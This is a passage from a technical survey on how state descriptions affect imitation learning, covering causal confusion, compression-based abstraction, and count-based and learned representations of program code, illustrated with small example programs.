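If an expert always takes the same action in a given state, the minimal description of the state is that action. An expert that acts partly at random needs a finer description. For example, if it submits 90 per cent of the time in one state and 60 per cent in another, a sufficient description has to distinguish the two states, so H(Z) − I(Z; A) overstates the surplus.

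### More descriptions need more demonstrations

A learner that treats every description separately needs examples of each. Nachum and Yang (2021), in *Provable Representation Learning for Imitation with Contrastive Fourier Features*, quantify this for a learner that first obtains a feature map φ from other data about the environment and then clones the expert from N state-action pairs. With finitely many states, its expected loss of reward is at most

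(1 + √D) · ε(φ) + C · √(|Z||A|/N).

Here |Z| is the number of distinct descriptions and |A| is the number of actions. The error ε(φ) measures how badly the description predicts rewards and next states, D measures how much the other data differ from the demonstrations, and C depends on the discount factor and the size of the rewards. A learner that uses the raw state has ε = 0, but its |Z| equals the number of states.

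N must grow in proportion to |Z| to keep the second term constant. Ten irrelevant yes-or-no features can multiply both the number of descriptions and the number of demonstrations that the bound requires by 1,024. A neural network may need far fewer demonstrations because it can generalise between similar descriptions.

The first term does not depend on whether the expert acts differently in the merged states. If a description predicts rewards and next states perfectly, averaging the expert's actions over the merged states does not reduce reward. Suppose an expert picks variable names by a rule that has no effect on the tests or on later work. A learner that misses the rule will choose different names from the expert but earn the same reward.

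This result requires predicting the next state itself rather than its description. Nachum and Yang construct a six-state environment in which a description perfectly predicts the rewards and the next description, yet a learner that clones from it does much worse than the expert. In their tests on 60 Atari games, two methods that predict the next description barely improved on plain cloning when they were trained separately from the cloning step. Descriptions that predict the next state raised performance by more than 40 per cent on over half the games. For each game, they trained the feature map on 50 million recorded steps and the cloned policy on only 10,000.

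An irrelevant feature can reduce the reward a reinforcement learning agent collects. In *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Abel (2020) added a colour to the state in an 11-by-11 grid divided into four rooms. One action repainted the whole grid in a random colour, with no effect on movement or reward. Agents that merged states with similar values collected more reward on average than agents that kept them apart. In a larger version without colours, the same kind of merging reduced about 200 states to about 150 and made almost no difference. Treating each room as a single state ruined learning.

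### Features that merely accompany the action

Surplus features can also mislead the learner when they correlate with the expert's action without causing it, and more data may not fix this. A standard example is a camera image that includes a car's dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A cloning learner can learn the rule "brake if the light is on". This rule predicts the driver's actions in recorded drives well, because a driver who is braking usually continues to brake. But on the road the learner never starts braking, because the light comes on only after it has braked.

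The example comes from de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine's *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). They call the failure causal misidentification, while others call it causal confusion or, as Shao and colleagues note, the latching problem. To test for it, they added the previous action to the state in five control tasks: MountainCar, Hopper (a simulated hopping robot), and three Atari games. In the Atari games, a small symbol on the screen showed the previous action. A comparison learner had the same network and demonstrations but no access to the previous action.

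Both learners predicted the expert's actions on held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. When they acted for themselves, the learner with the extra feature needed many more demonstrations to match the other, or never matched it. In Pong, it had the lower prediction error but earned less reward.

De Haan and colleagues point to the same pattern in an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which learners drove a car in a realistic video game. Some learners saw only an overhead image, and others also saw the car's past positions.

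| Measure | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Something similar could happen with code. Suppose a programmer alternates between reading ten files and making ten edits. A learner that always repeats the last action agrees with the programmer on 90 per cent of steps, but once it starts reading, it never edits anything.

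Mutual information does not reveal which feature is misleading. In MountainCar, the two true causes of the expert's action carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits about it, while the misleading feature, the previous action, carried 0.654. Ranking features by mutual information would therefore place the previous action above a true cause. Standard methods of causal discovery check whether a feature still predicts the action once the previous state and action are known. Under this condition, all three features carried less than 0.03 bits, which would suggest that none was a cause. The check fails because the previous state and action largely determine the current state, so even a true cause adds almost no information. A description that is sufficient to predict the expert's actions in the demonstrations may therefore fail once the learner's own actions change which states occur.

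### Finding out what the expert acted on

De Haan and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by experiment. Given n features, they train one network on randomly masked inputs, so that it contains a policy for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of features. They then run some of these policies, fit a linear model that predicts total reward from the features included, and choose the subset with the highest predicted reward. Alternatively, they ask the expert to label the states on which the policies disagree most.

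On MountainCar and Hopper, tens of trial episodes were enough to find the true causes and recover most of the lost performance. Trial episodes also helped on all three Atari games, but expert labels did not. The extra feature did not noticeably harm GAIL, which trains on the learner's own behaviour. But GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper and never rose above chance on the Atari games.

The masks work best when each feature is either a cause or a nuisance. After a random rotation mixed the MountainCar features, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial episodes and from −140 to −165 with expert labels.

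Searching over subsets also becomes impractical for large inputs, such as the 153,600 numbers output by the image encoder in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025). That paper's robot succeeded only 2 per cent of the time when its policy received the complete observation. Irrelevant data may be one reason, but the paper also suggests that the policy may have had too little training with complete observations, so the figure is weak evidence about the effect of irrelevant data alone.

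Several later methods use outside knowledge to narrow the search. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) relies on domain knowledge to avoid nuisance features. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people look to guide a behavioral cloning learner. It also improves an earlier method, OREO, which hides whole objects at random during training so that the policy can't depend on any one of them.

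A learner is especially likely to depend on a surplus feature when it also lacks information the expert used. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) studies an extra input that is a noisy signal of a hidden factor behind the expert's action. Adding this input can improve predictions on the demonstrations, but the policy may fail if the relation between the signal and the factor changes.

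### Compression as a training objective

Instead of testing features one at a time, a designer can penalise the size of the whole description. Abel, Arumugam and colleagues (2019), in *State Abstraction as Compression in Apprenticeship Learning*, introduced a method of this kind, which Abel's thesis develops further. It groups states into abstract states and aims to minimise

(number of abstract states) + β · (reward lost relative to the expert),

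where β sets the price of lost reward. Because this is hard to minimise directly, their algorithm, DIBS, works on a substitute:

H(Z) + β · E[KL(π_E(· | s) ‖ π(· | φ(s)))].

The first term is the entropy of the abstract states. The second is the divergence between the expert's and the learner's action probabilities, averaged over the states the expert visits.

DIBS starts from a random grouping and repeats three steps:

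1. It moves each state to the abstract state z with the highest value of log p(z) − β · KL, which favours groups that are common and in which the expert acts similarly.
2. It recalculates how common each group is.
3. It sets the policy for each group to the expert's average policy over the states in it.

The process stops when nothing changes by more than a small threshold. It finds a local optimum, which may not be the best grouping overall.

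In the running example, putting P, Q and R in one group gives 0 bits of entropy and a divergence term of 0.918β. Grouping them by function gives 0.918 bits of entropy and no divergence. The functional grouping therefore has the lower total when β is above 1, and the single group does when β is below 1. Trigrams give a total of 1.585 bits at every β, which is never the lowest.

The substitute is useful only if a small divergence implies a small loss of reward. Nachum and Yang prove that an average divergence of k, measured with natural logarithms, reduces total reward by at most R_max · √(2k)/(1 − γ)², where R_max is the largest reward per step. The bound in Abel's thesis has only one factor of 1/(1 − γ), which makes it too low when a single mistake forfeits all later reward. For example, if the expert earns the maximum at every step and γ = 0.99, a learner with a 1 per cent chance of such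 a mistake per step loses about half the expert's total, but Abel's bound allows a loss of only about 14 per cent.

Abel tested DIBS in the four-room grid with an expert that followed the best policy but acted at random 5 per cent of the time. At β = 0, DIBS put all states into a single group, and the policy did much worse than the expert. With two abstract states, the policy came close to the expert's performance. At β = 1, DIBS found four abstract states, roughly one for each direction of movement, and the policy almost matched the expert.

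Abel then ran Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on the groupings. Within 100 episodes, the grouping from β = 1 gave the best results. Over 1,000 episodes, Q-learning on the original states overtook every grouped version, because a fixed grouping limits which policies the agent can learn. The performance of a version for images, tested on the Atari game Breakout, also came closer to the expert's as β rose but levelled off below it.

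Grouping states by the expert's action alone would give an even simpler description for an expert that never acts at random. Abel objects that this grouping can make further learning harder and would not suit an expert that does act at random. A learner can also safely discard less information when it has more tasks. When Abel combined the groupings for four goals, one in each corner of the grid, many states that would have been merged for one task had to stay separate.

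The right amount of compression can also change during training. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) proposes starting with a coarse description and refining it once the remaining learning error is as small as the error caused by the coarseness. In small simulated environments, this method reached nearly optimal performance with heavily compressed states and actions. It measures similarity by rewards and transitions, so unlike DIBS it does not need an expert.

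### Learned descriptions and masks

Many feature maps are trained on a separate task that does not use the expert's actions, such as reconstructing an image. In *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation*, Chen, Toyer and colleagues compared five such methods on ten image-based tasks. None did much better on most tasks than cloning with image augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, for example by shifting or rotating them.

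Anyone who augments data assumes that the task does not need the information being altered. Augmentation raised the cloning score from 452 to 874 on a target-reaching task, but lowered it from 940 to 730 on a task that involves spinning an object with a robotic finger. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the use of rotation as an augmentation, because the right action depends on the finger's angle.

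The researchers also examined why the learned descriptions added so little. In CoinRun, a platform game, one method trained the network to tell video frames apart. The network's output came to depend mainly on the background, which changes quickly as the player moves, and less on obstacles and coins. A feature that varies a lot helps tell states apart but may be irrelevant to the choice of action.

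*TransMASK* (Parekh, Culbertson and Losey) uses the imitation loss to select features. It multiplies the state s by a square matrix M and trains M together with the policy, which receives only Ms. An expert's action does not change when an irrelevant feature changes, so the columns of M for such features should shrink towards zero during training. The method achieved up to 15 per cent higher performance than the next best method under unchanged conditions, and about 9 per cent higher success when the surroundings changed.

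They reject compression objectives like the one DIBS uses, partly because β is hard to choose and partly because the description can collapse into a code for the action. For a single task and a predictable expert, though, a code for the action is the minimal sufficient description. The collapse is a problem mainly when the description has to work for other tasks or under changed conditions.

Their method relies on the demonstrations to separate features that cause the expert's actions from features that merely occur alongside them. If two features always have the same value in the data, any division of weight between them fits equally well, and one cannot tell from the gradients which one the expert used. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that should reach for a cup but infers the cup's position from a nearby bowl. The robot acts correctly during training but makes mistakes once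 someone moves the bowl.

### What counts as surplus in code

If the expert cares only about what a program computes, the ideal description would be the same for two programs exactly when they compute the same function. No algorithm can produce such a description for all programs, because Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of the function that an arbitrary program computes.

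No computable feature map can provide ideal descriptions, which match exactly when two programs are equivalent. For any program M, let program A run M and then return 2x + 2, and let program B return 2x + 2 immediately. A and B are equivalent exactly when M eventually stops. Comparing their ideal descriptions would therefore reveal whether M stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

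Every computable feature map must separate some equivalent programs, merge some that are not equivalent, or do both. The full source text separates equivalent programs that are written differently, but never merges programs that are not equivalent. The results of a fixed set of tests mostly err by merging programs that are not equivalent, though a time limit can also separate two equivalent programs that run at different speeds.

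This is less of an obstacle in practice because a task rarely involves all programs. Programs like P, Q and R, which only add constants to x or multiply it by constants, compute functions of the form ax + b. The outputs on two different inputs determine a and b, so running two such programs on 0 and 1 shows whether they are equivalent. P and R both return 2 and 4, while Q returns 1 and 3. These tests also distinguish `; x += 5 ;` from P and R, although it passed the single test with x = 3.

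Rice's theorem also limits the expert, which cannot determine program equivalence in general. If the expert decides by running a finite set of tests, the results of those tests are a sufficient description for the learner, because it only has to reproduce the expert's decisions. This holds even for programs on which the tests give the wrong verdict.

Some experts, however, act on more than function. An expert that only runs tests does not need names, comments or style, but a code reviewer may reject a correct program because it is hard to read. Suppose the reviewer wants the code to follow the specification's wording, "add one, then double", and so accepts P but rejects R as well as Q. The functional class still groups P with R, though they now lead to different actions, so the information it gives about the action falls from 0.918 bits to 0.252. Removing names and comments to make programs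 more uniform can cause aliasing in the same way.

Whether to keep such details depends on what the learner is for. A learner rewarded only for passing tests can ignore them, even if that makes it a less faithful copy of the reviewer. If the aim is to reproduce the reviewer's decisions, the designer needs to know whether a comment influenced those decisions or just appeared alongside them. As with the brake light, the designer can test this by changing the comment, leaving the rest of the program alone, and asking the reviewer again. A fixed archive of past reviews does not allow that experiment, although it may contain pairs of programs that differ in little besides the comment.

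## Word counts and n-grams as descriptions of code

Token counts differ between some equivalent programs and are identical for some different ones. But they require no training and little computation, and on some tasks they perform almost as well as much larger models.

### From source text to a vector

A *tokeniser* splits source text into tokens, such as names, numbers and operators. Program P, `; x += 1 ; x *= 2 ;`, has nine tokens, six of them distinct. Its bag-of-words vector holds one count for each distinct token in the training programs.

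| Program | `;` | `x` | `+=` | `*=` | `1` | `2` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive tokens. An n-gram starts at every token except the last n − 1, so the number of n-grams in a program of L tokens is L − n + 1. P has eight bigrams (n = 2) and seven trigrams (n = 3).

Bigram counts do not distinguish P from Q. Both programs contain `; x` twice, and `x +=`, `+= 1`, `1 ;`, `x *=`, `*= 2` and `2 ;` once each. A bigram can include the semicolon between two statements and only one of the tokens next to it. A trigram centred on that semicolon includes both, so P has `1 ; x` where Q has `2 ; x`. The other six trigrams are the same.

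Trigrams also fail on programs with three statements. The program `; x += 1 ; x *= 2 ; x += 3 ;` computes 2x + 5. Swapping its first two statements gives 2x + 4 but leaves every trigram count unchanged. 4-gram counts distinguish these two programs, but no fixed n distinguishes every pair. Let A and B be two pieces of code whose order matters, and let S be a stretch of code that has no effect and is at least n − 1 tokens long. The sequences S A S B S and S B S A S then have identical n-gram counts, because no window of n tokens contains tokens from both A and B.

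### Sparsity and tf-idf weights

With V distinct tokens, there are Vⁿ possible n-grams. The six tokens in the example allow 36 bigrams and 216 trigrams. *From Document to Program Embeddings*, by Martinet, Cleuziou and colleagues, uses a collection of about 5,700 student Python programs with 94 distinct tokens, which allow 830,584 trigrams. The average program has 65 tokens and so 63 trigrams, which means that more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in its vector are zero. Such a vector is called *sparse*. Even the whole collection contains only about 360,000 trigrams, counting repeats, so most possible trigrams never occur in it. A learner has no evidence about an n-gram that first appears after training.

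Larger units make this worse. The same programs contain 1,595 distinct instructions, about ten per program, and two instructions count as unrelated even if they differ in only one token. Martinet and colleagues trained program vectors on each type of unit and tested them on analogies such as changing an addition to a multiplication. Vectors trained on the tokens of the source text solved 96 per cent of the analogies about what programs compute, while those trained on whole instructions solved almost none.

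Raw counts give most weight to tokens that occur everywhere, such as `;`. *Tf-idf*, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, corrects for this by multiplying each count by a measure of rarity:

tfidf(t, d) = count(t, d) · ln(N / N_t).

Here N is the number of programs in the collection and N_t is the number that contain token t. If the collection consists of P, Q and R, every token except `1` occurs in all three programs and gets weight 0. P and Q each have one non-zero entry, ln(3/2) ≈ 0.41 for `1`, and R's vector is all zeros. Many implementations adjust the formula so that no weight is zero. Either way, the weights depend on how common a token is, not on the expert's actions, so a rare name gets a high weight even if the expert ignored it.

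### When a correct program resembles a faulty one

A *nearest-neighbour* learner copies the action the expert took in the most similar recorded state. Suppose the demonstrations contain program P, which the expert submitted, and program Q, which it edited. The learner is then given program R, which is correct.

| Trigram of R | Also in P | Also in Q |
|---|---|---|
| `; x *=` | yes | yes |
| `x *= 2` | yes | yes |
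| `*= 2 ;` | yes | yes |
| `2 ; x` | no | yes |
| `; x +=` | yes | yes |
| `x += 2` | no | no |
| `+= 2 ;` | no | no |

R shares five of its seven trigrams with Q and four with P, so the learner wrongly edits R. The trigrams reflect that Q and R both multiply before they add. But R adds 2 instead of 1 to make up for the different order, and the counts don't capture how one difference offsets the other.

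Tf-idf makes the mistake more likely. It gives weight 0 to the four trigrams that R shares with P, because they occur in all three programs. R then shares no weighted trigram with P but still shares `2 ; x` with Q. A linear classifier trained on P and Q would also fail. P and Q differ only in the trigrams `1 ; x` and `2 ; x`, so the classifier would learn to treat `2 ; x` as a sign of a faulty program. With word counts or bigrams, R is equally close to P and Q, so the learner would have to guess.

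### What counts keep and lose

A count vector records which operations a program uses, which libraries it names and roughly how long it is. Names and comments also reveal the topic, so a file that contains the word `invoice` forty times probably deals with invoices.

A vector of n-gram counts loses the order of the code beyond n tokens. It also loses *data flow*, meaning which earlier assignment supplies the value that a later line uses. In a 60-line function, trigram counts do not show whether the `total` in the last line got its value in line 3 or line 50. The vector also loses *scope*, the part of a program in which a name refers to a particular variable. If two functions each have their own variable `i`, the vector adds their counts together.

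Losing word order does no harm if other knowledge can restore it. Tessler, Zahavy and colleagues (*Action Assembly*, 2019) trained an imitation learner for the text-based game Zork1 to produce each command as an unordered set of words. Simple rules then turned "sword" and "take" into "take sword", because a verb comes before its object. Grammar can't restore the order of a program's operations in this way, because it doesn't determine whether the program should add before it multiplies.

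### Rewriting code without changing its behaviour

*Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) organises 51 rewrites that preserve what a program does. Three common types of rewrite affect counts differently.

Renaming a variable moves its count to another entry of the vector. If P and the code around it use `y` instead of `x`, the renamed program shares only two of the original's seven trigrams, while the faulty program Q shares six.

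Reordering independent statements leaves the word counts unchanged, but turning `a = 1 ; b = 2 ;` into `b = 2 ; a = 1 ;` replaces two of the six trigrams. Ignoring the order is correct here, though not in P and Q. Whether the order matters depends on data flow, which neither word counts nor trigrams record.

Adding dead code, which never runs or has no effect on the result, only increases word counts. Even so, it can give any two programs A and B identical word-count vectors without changing how either behaves. To do this, we copy the text of B into a branch of A that never runs, and copy the original text of A into B in the same way.

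Normalising identifiers fixes the first problem by replacing every variable name with the same placeholder. Martinet and colleagues do this because programmers choose very different names when implementing the same algorithm. They also replace function names, imported names and constants, and treat comments similarly.

Replacing every name with the same placeholder also discards information. `a - b` and `b - a` both become `VAR - VAR`. If numbers are replaced too, Q and R both become `; VAR *= NUM ; VAR += NUM ;`, so no choice of n can separate the faulty program from the correct one. Names also carry much of the information about topic, which word counts capture well.

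Richer descriptions are sensitive to rewriting too. Xu and colleagues tested clone detectors, which predict whether two pieces of code do the same thing. They measured performance by F1, which ranges from 0 to 100 per cent and penalises both missed clones and false alarms. In 25 tests, a detector based on tokens, syntax trees or graphs scored above 90 per cent on the original code. In 21 of these tests, the score fell by at least 10 points after the researchers applied all 51 rewrites together.

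### AutoPhase: counting compiled code

AutoPhase is a system that chooses the order in which a compiler applies its optimisations, called passes. Its features count parts of the compiled program instead of source tokens. Huang, Haj-Ali and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPhase*, first translate each C program into an *intermediate representation* (IR), the simplified form on which a compiler works. The IR divides the program into *basic blocks*, runs of instructions with no branches inside them, and connects the blocks by edges that show where execution can go next. AutoPhase then extracts 56 numbers, which cover:

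- instructions of each type, such as additions, multiplications, memory loads and comparisons
- blocks, edges and branches, including how many blocks have one, two or more predecessors
- phi nodes, which select a value according to the block that execution came from
- constants, with separate counts for 0 and 1
- totals, such as all instructions and all memory instructions.

The features exclude variable names because they record each instruction's type, not the names of the values it uses. Compilation removes comments and formatting. A copy of P with renamed variables therefore gets the same 56 numbers as P, with no need for placeholders.

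Some counts also reflect the code's structure. A *critical edge* leads from a block with several exits to a block with several entrances, and such edges are common in loops. Huang and colleagues found that the number of critical edges was important for predicting whether a pass that restructures loops would help.

AutoPhase's features still don't capture the order of instructions within a block or the data flow between them. In a direct translation, P and Q each contain one addition, one multiplication and the same constants, so their vectors are identical. The constant 1 appears one fewer time in R, so its vector differs. AutoPhase groups the three programs just as bag-of-words does. A pass that simplified P to 2x + 2 could bring it closer to R, so the grouping also depends on which passes have already run.

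Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the 56 features leave the state only partly observable. In some versions, the agent also receives a bag-of-words description of how many times each pass has been applied so far. These counts omit the order of the passes, which matters in the paper's opening example, a program that normalises a list of n numbers. One pass moves a repeated calculation out of a loop, and another replaces a function call with the function's body. In that order, the running time grows in proportion to n, while in the reverse order it grows with n². Both orders produce the same pass counts, although the program features may still differ.

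The scale and number of the features matter too. After training on 100 random programs, agents optimised nine unfamiliar ones. Dividing each count by the program's original number of instructions gave a 4 per cent speed-up over the compiler's standard high setting, while taking logarithms of the counts gave 3 per cent. In training, agents that used only the more important features and compiler passes earned more reward than an agent that used them all, even when that agent trained for 20 times as many steps. The researchers removed passes as well as features, so removing features may explain only part of the difference.

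### Tasks that depend on topic or style

Behavioural cloning is supervised prediction, so ordinary classification and search tasks give some idea of what a learner could extract from word and n-gram counts. However, these tasks do not involve an expert who acts on different features from the learner's.

Finding the files that a programmer needs to edit depends largely on what the files are about. In *Embeddings vs. Grep*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared search methods that rank the files in a repository using a written description of a change. They used 1,265 descriptions from ten Python projects. One method was BM25, a formula that scores a file by the words it shares with the description, giving rare words more weight. The other compared embeddings, which are vectors produced by a trained neural network. The researchers measured performance with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1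 and is higher when the right files appear near the top of the first ten results.

| Source of descriptions | Word matching | Embeddings | Word matching with added identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited benchmark | 0.498 | 0.532 | 0.613 |
| Code changes, 2022 | 0.447 | 0.572 | 0.635 |
| Code changes, 2023 | 0.455 | 0.544 | 0.603 |
| Code changes, 2026 | 0.539 | 0.597 | 0.651 |

For the last column, a language model expanded each description with identifiers that the code was likely to contain. Word matching then scored higher than embeddings on every set, but the lead was statistically clear only on the edited benchmark. These public projects may have been in the model's training data, so part of the gain could come from memorization.

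Embeddings had their largest advantage when a description shared no rare word with the right file. They led by 0.125 in the quarter of descriptions whose shared words were most common, and trailed by 0.046 in the quarter whose shared words were rarest.

For one change to the data library pandas, the ranking of the right file depended on how the change was worded. The programmer's title contained "DOC" and "docs", which moved documentation files up the word-matching ranking, and the right file came eighth. Embeddings ranked it first. After a language model restated the change in terms closer to the code, word matching ranked the file first and embeddings ranked it seventh. Combining the two rankings gave better results on average than either method alone.

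Style tasks give more mixed results. *Source Code Authorship Attribution Does Not Generalize from Competitions to Classrooms* (2026) cites an earlier system that fed tf-idf-weighted n-grams to a neural network. That system identified who wrote programming-contest entries with 92 to 97 per cent accuracy, among as many as 8,903 candidates. The newer paper's title indicates that this success may not carry over to coursework.

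N-grams can also help distinguish human-written from AI-written code. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, compared 787,562 human-written functions with AI-written versions of the same functions. They used n-gram models to measure how predictable the code was. After controlling for size, they found that this measure separated human from AI authors, while standard complexity measures were of little help.

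In another test of AI-code detection, character n-grams did worse than chance. Ispas and Nisioi (2026), in *Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, trained a linear classifier on tf-idf counts of runs of two to five characters. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, was 0.266, compared with 0.737 for CodeBERT, a neural network pretrained on code. Assigning labels by coin toss would score at least 0.33 on average.

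The training data covered only Python, C++ and Java, while the test added languages such as JavaScript and Go. Character patterns that indicate AI authorship in Python may mean something else in Go. CodeBERT also had balanced training data and an adjusted decision threshold, so the gap is not due to the features alone. When the task was to name the model that wrote the code and the training data covered eight languages, the gap was smaller, with a score of 0.255 against 0.422 for the best neural network.

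### Tasks that depend on behaviour

Higgins and Alvarez (2026), in *LLM-Based Embeddings for Program Analysis and Optimization*, compared embeddings from large language models with networks given instruction counts, some AutoPhase features, or both for each basic block. These networks were also given the connections between blocks, so they had more information than a plain count vector provides. The first task was to identify which of 104 programming problems a program solved. The best count-based network misclassified 4.05 per cent of programs, compared with 1.54 per cent for the best embeddings and 5.63 per cent for CodeBERT.

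The second task was to predict whether a program would run faster on a computer's main processor or on its graphics chip. Embeddings did better than counts when similar programs could appear in both training and test data. When the test programs came from collections absent from training, the best embeddings reached 76.0 per cent accuracy for an AMD graphics chip, and the best count-based network reached 75.4. For an NVIDIA chip, the embeddings reached 50.9 per cent and the count-based network 60.6. Averaging the embeddings instead of combining them with a trained layer raised their best NVIDIA score to 62.4 per cent. Accuracy varied widely between collections, so neither description has a clear advantage on unfamiliar programs.

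A classifier can score well on a task about code behaviour without using information about behaviour. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) tested a classifier on three data sets of functions with and without security flaws, giving it only word counts.

| Data set | F1 with word counts | F1 of best published method |
|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Devign | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| DiverseVul | 0.11 | 0.48 |

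On BigVul and Devign, word counts performed almost as well as methods that need much more compute, probably because some words correlate with the "vulnerable" label. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) found a similar cue in an older data set, where certain buffer sizes occurred in only one class. A linear classifier using n-gram counts did better on that data set than VulDeePecker, a neural network designed for the task. Such a cue predicts the label without being a reason for it, much as the brake light on a dashboard predicts braking without causing it.

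Two security researchers also examined 300 functions labelled vulnerable in the three newer data sets. Only 151 contained a real flaw, and each flaw depended on something outside the function, such as the values other code passed to it. A learner that receives only the function's text therefore lacks information it needs to recognise these flaws, whether it counts the tokens or processes them in order.

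## Learned embeddings of code

Word and n-gram counts follow a formula that someone chose in advance. An *embedding model* is a neural network whose training determines how it turns a piece of code into a vector, the *code embedding*. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Latent Space*, write such a model as a function f_θ from inputs to vectors of d numbers, where θ stands for the network's adjustable weights. Researchers usually compare two embeddings u and v by their *cosine similarity*,

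u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus this number.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error on some task, such as filling in a missing token. Two programs get similar vectors if that helps with the task. A network that predicts function names can give the same vector to two functions called `sort` even if they sort in different ways, but a network that reproduces the source text has to give them different vectors to reproduce both. Neither task uses the expert's decisions, so the vectors separate the states that the expert treats differently only if the training task requires the same distinctions.

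Programs P, Q and R again serve as a simple example, in which P and R are correct and Q is faulty. The claims below about them come from reasoning about how each method works, not from measurements.

### Learning from surrounding text

The oldest approach treats code like prose. In *Learning student program embeddings using abstract execution traces*, Cleuziou and Flouvat describe a version of word2vec in which a network predicts each word from the few words before and after it. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Cleuziou and Flouvat argue that this works less well for code, because the vocabulary is small and almost every combination of tokens occurs. For example, `*=` stands between `x` and `2` in P, and `+=` stands between them in R. Although the two operators do different things, they have the same neighbours.

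Averaging the token vectors would give P and Q the same program vector, since they contain the same tokens. A related method, doc2vec, learns a vector for each text and uses it as an extra input when predicting that text's words. With one token of context on each side, P and Q produce the same prediction problems except at the middle semicolon, so training would do little to separate their vectors.

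CodeBERT, the pretrained network mentioned earlier, is a Transformer, so it computes each token's vector from all the tokens in the input and their positions. It is trained to predict hidden tokens in code and natural-language text. If the hidden token is the `1` in P, the network can do well by learning that programs often add 1. A description of the program's purpose could help more, but common patterns are enough to predict many tokens.

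A Transformer receives the order of the tokens, so it can give P and Q different vectors. But the training task provides no particular reason to place P near R. Q and R would probably be closest, because they differ in only one token.

### Learning from structure

A parser turns source text into an *abstract syntax tree*, which shows how the parts of a program fit inside one another. Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues (2018), in *code2vec*, describe a function by the paths between the leaves of this tree. The statement `x = 7;` contains the path

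(x, Name ↑ Assign ↓ Integer, 7),

where the arrows show moves up and down the tree. The network learns a vector for each leaf value and each path. It combines the three vectors for a leaf, a path and another leaf into one vector c_i, and the code embedding v is a weighted average of these:

v = Σ_i α_i c_i, with α_i = exp(c_i · a) / Σ_j exp(c_j · a).

The learned vector a gives more weight to paths that help with the training task, which is to predict the function's name from v.

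Alon and colleagues trained code2vec on 14 million Java methods. One example method loops over a list called `elements` and returns true if it finds `target`. The path from `elements` through the loop and its condition to `true` received the highest weight, 0.23, and the network correctly predicted the name `contains`. It also correctly predicted the names `get` and `indexOf` for two methods with almost the same structure. Code2vec's predicted names had an F1 score of 58.4, compared with 49.9 for an earlier method that used syntax paths without a neural network.

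A function's name indicates its purpose better than neighbouring tokens do. However, a faulty function usually has the same name as a correct one, so training on names does little to help the network distinguish a correct `contains` from one that skips the last element.

The paper's formal definition includes each path in both directions, so P and Q have the same paths and the same vector. The paths show that the two statements belong to the same block, but not which comes first. Taking each pair of leaves only once, from left to right, would preserve the order. R has its own vector either way, because it contains no `1`.

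Later work questioned how well such vectors transfer to other tasks. *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) cites a study by Kang and colleagues in which code2vec's token vectors did not reliably generalise to tasks such as clone detection. In *A Comparison of Code Embeddings and Beyond* (2021), Han, Wang and colleagues tested six models based on syntax trees and found that their performance was generally unstable across three tasks.

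IR2Vec learns a vector for each kind of operation, data type and operand in a compiler's intermediate representation, and combines them into vectors for instructions, functions and whole programs. *POSET-RL* (Jain, Andaluri and colleagues, 2022) used it to describe programs to an agent that chooses compiler passes. If IR2Vec only added the learned vectors, P and Q would again have identical vectors. It can also use data flow, which can separate them because P multiplies the result of the addition, while Q adds to the result of the multiplication. But if all constants share one vector, Q and R become identical, because both multiply by a constant and then add a constant. The learner would then confuse a faulty program with a correct one.

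Program graphs represent data flow directly. The GGNN model in Han and colleagues' comparison adds edges for control flow and data flow to the syntax tree. ProGraML builds a similar graph for compiled code, with nodes for instructions, variables and constants. A graph neural network gives each node a starting vector and repeatedly updates it using its neighbours' vectors. After k rounds, a node's vector can reflect anything up to k edges away. The network then combines the node vectors into one vector for the program.

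In P's graph, a data-flow path leads from the addition to the multiplication, and in Q's graph it leads from the multiplication to the addition. Fifty unrelated lines between the two statements would not break this path, but they would keep trigram counts from capturing the order. The graph still gives no reason to place P near R, because their operations come in a different order.

### Learning from behaviour

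Running programs provides more direct evidence of what they do. Piech, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Program Embeddings to Propagate Feedback on Student Code*, represent a program by its effect on the values of its variables. The *precondition* is the set of values before the program runs, and the *postcondition* is the set of values afterwards. A network encodes each as a vector f, and the embedding of program A is the matrix M_A for which

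f_after = M_A f_before.

For P, Q and R, a suitable encoding is f(x) = (x, 1). Adding a constant to x or multiplying x by a constant then corresponds to a 2-by-2 matrix. Running two statements in a row corresponds to multiplying their matrices, with the later statement's matrix on the left. In the table, a semicolon separates the two rows of a matrix.

| Program | Second statement × first statement | Result |
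|---|---|---|
| P | (2 0; 0 1) × (1 1; 0 1) | (2 2; 0 1) |
| Q | (1 1; 0 1) × (2 0; 0 1) | (2 1; 0 1) |
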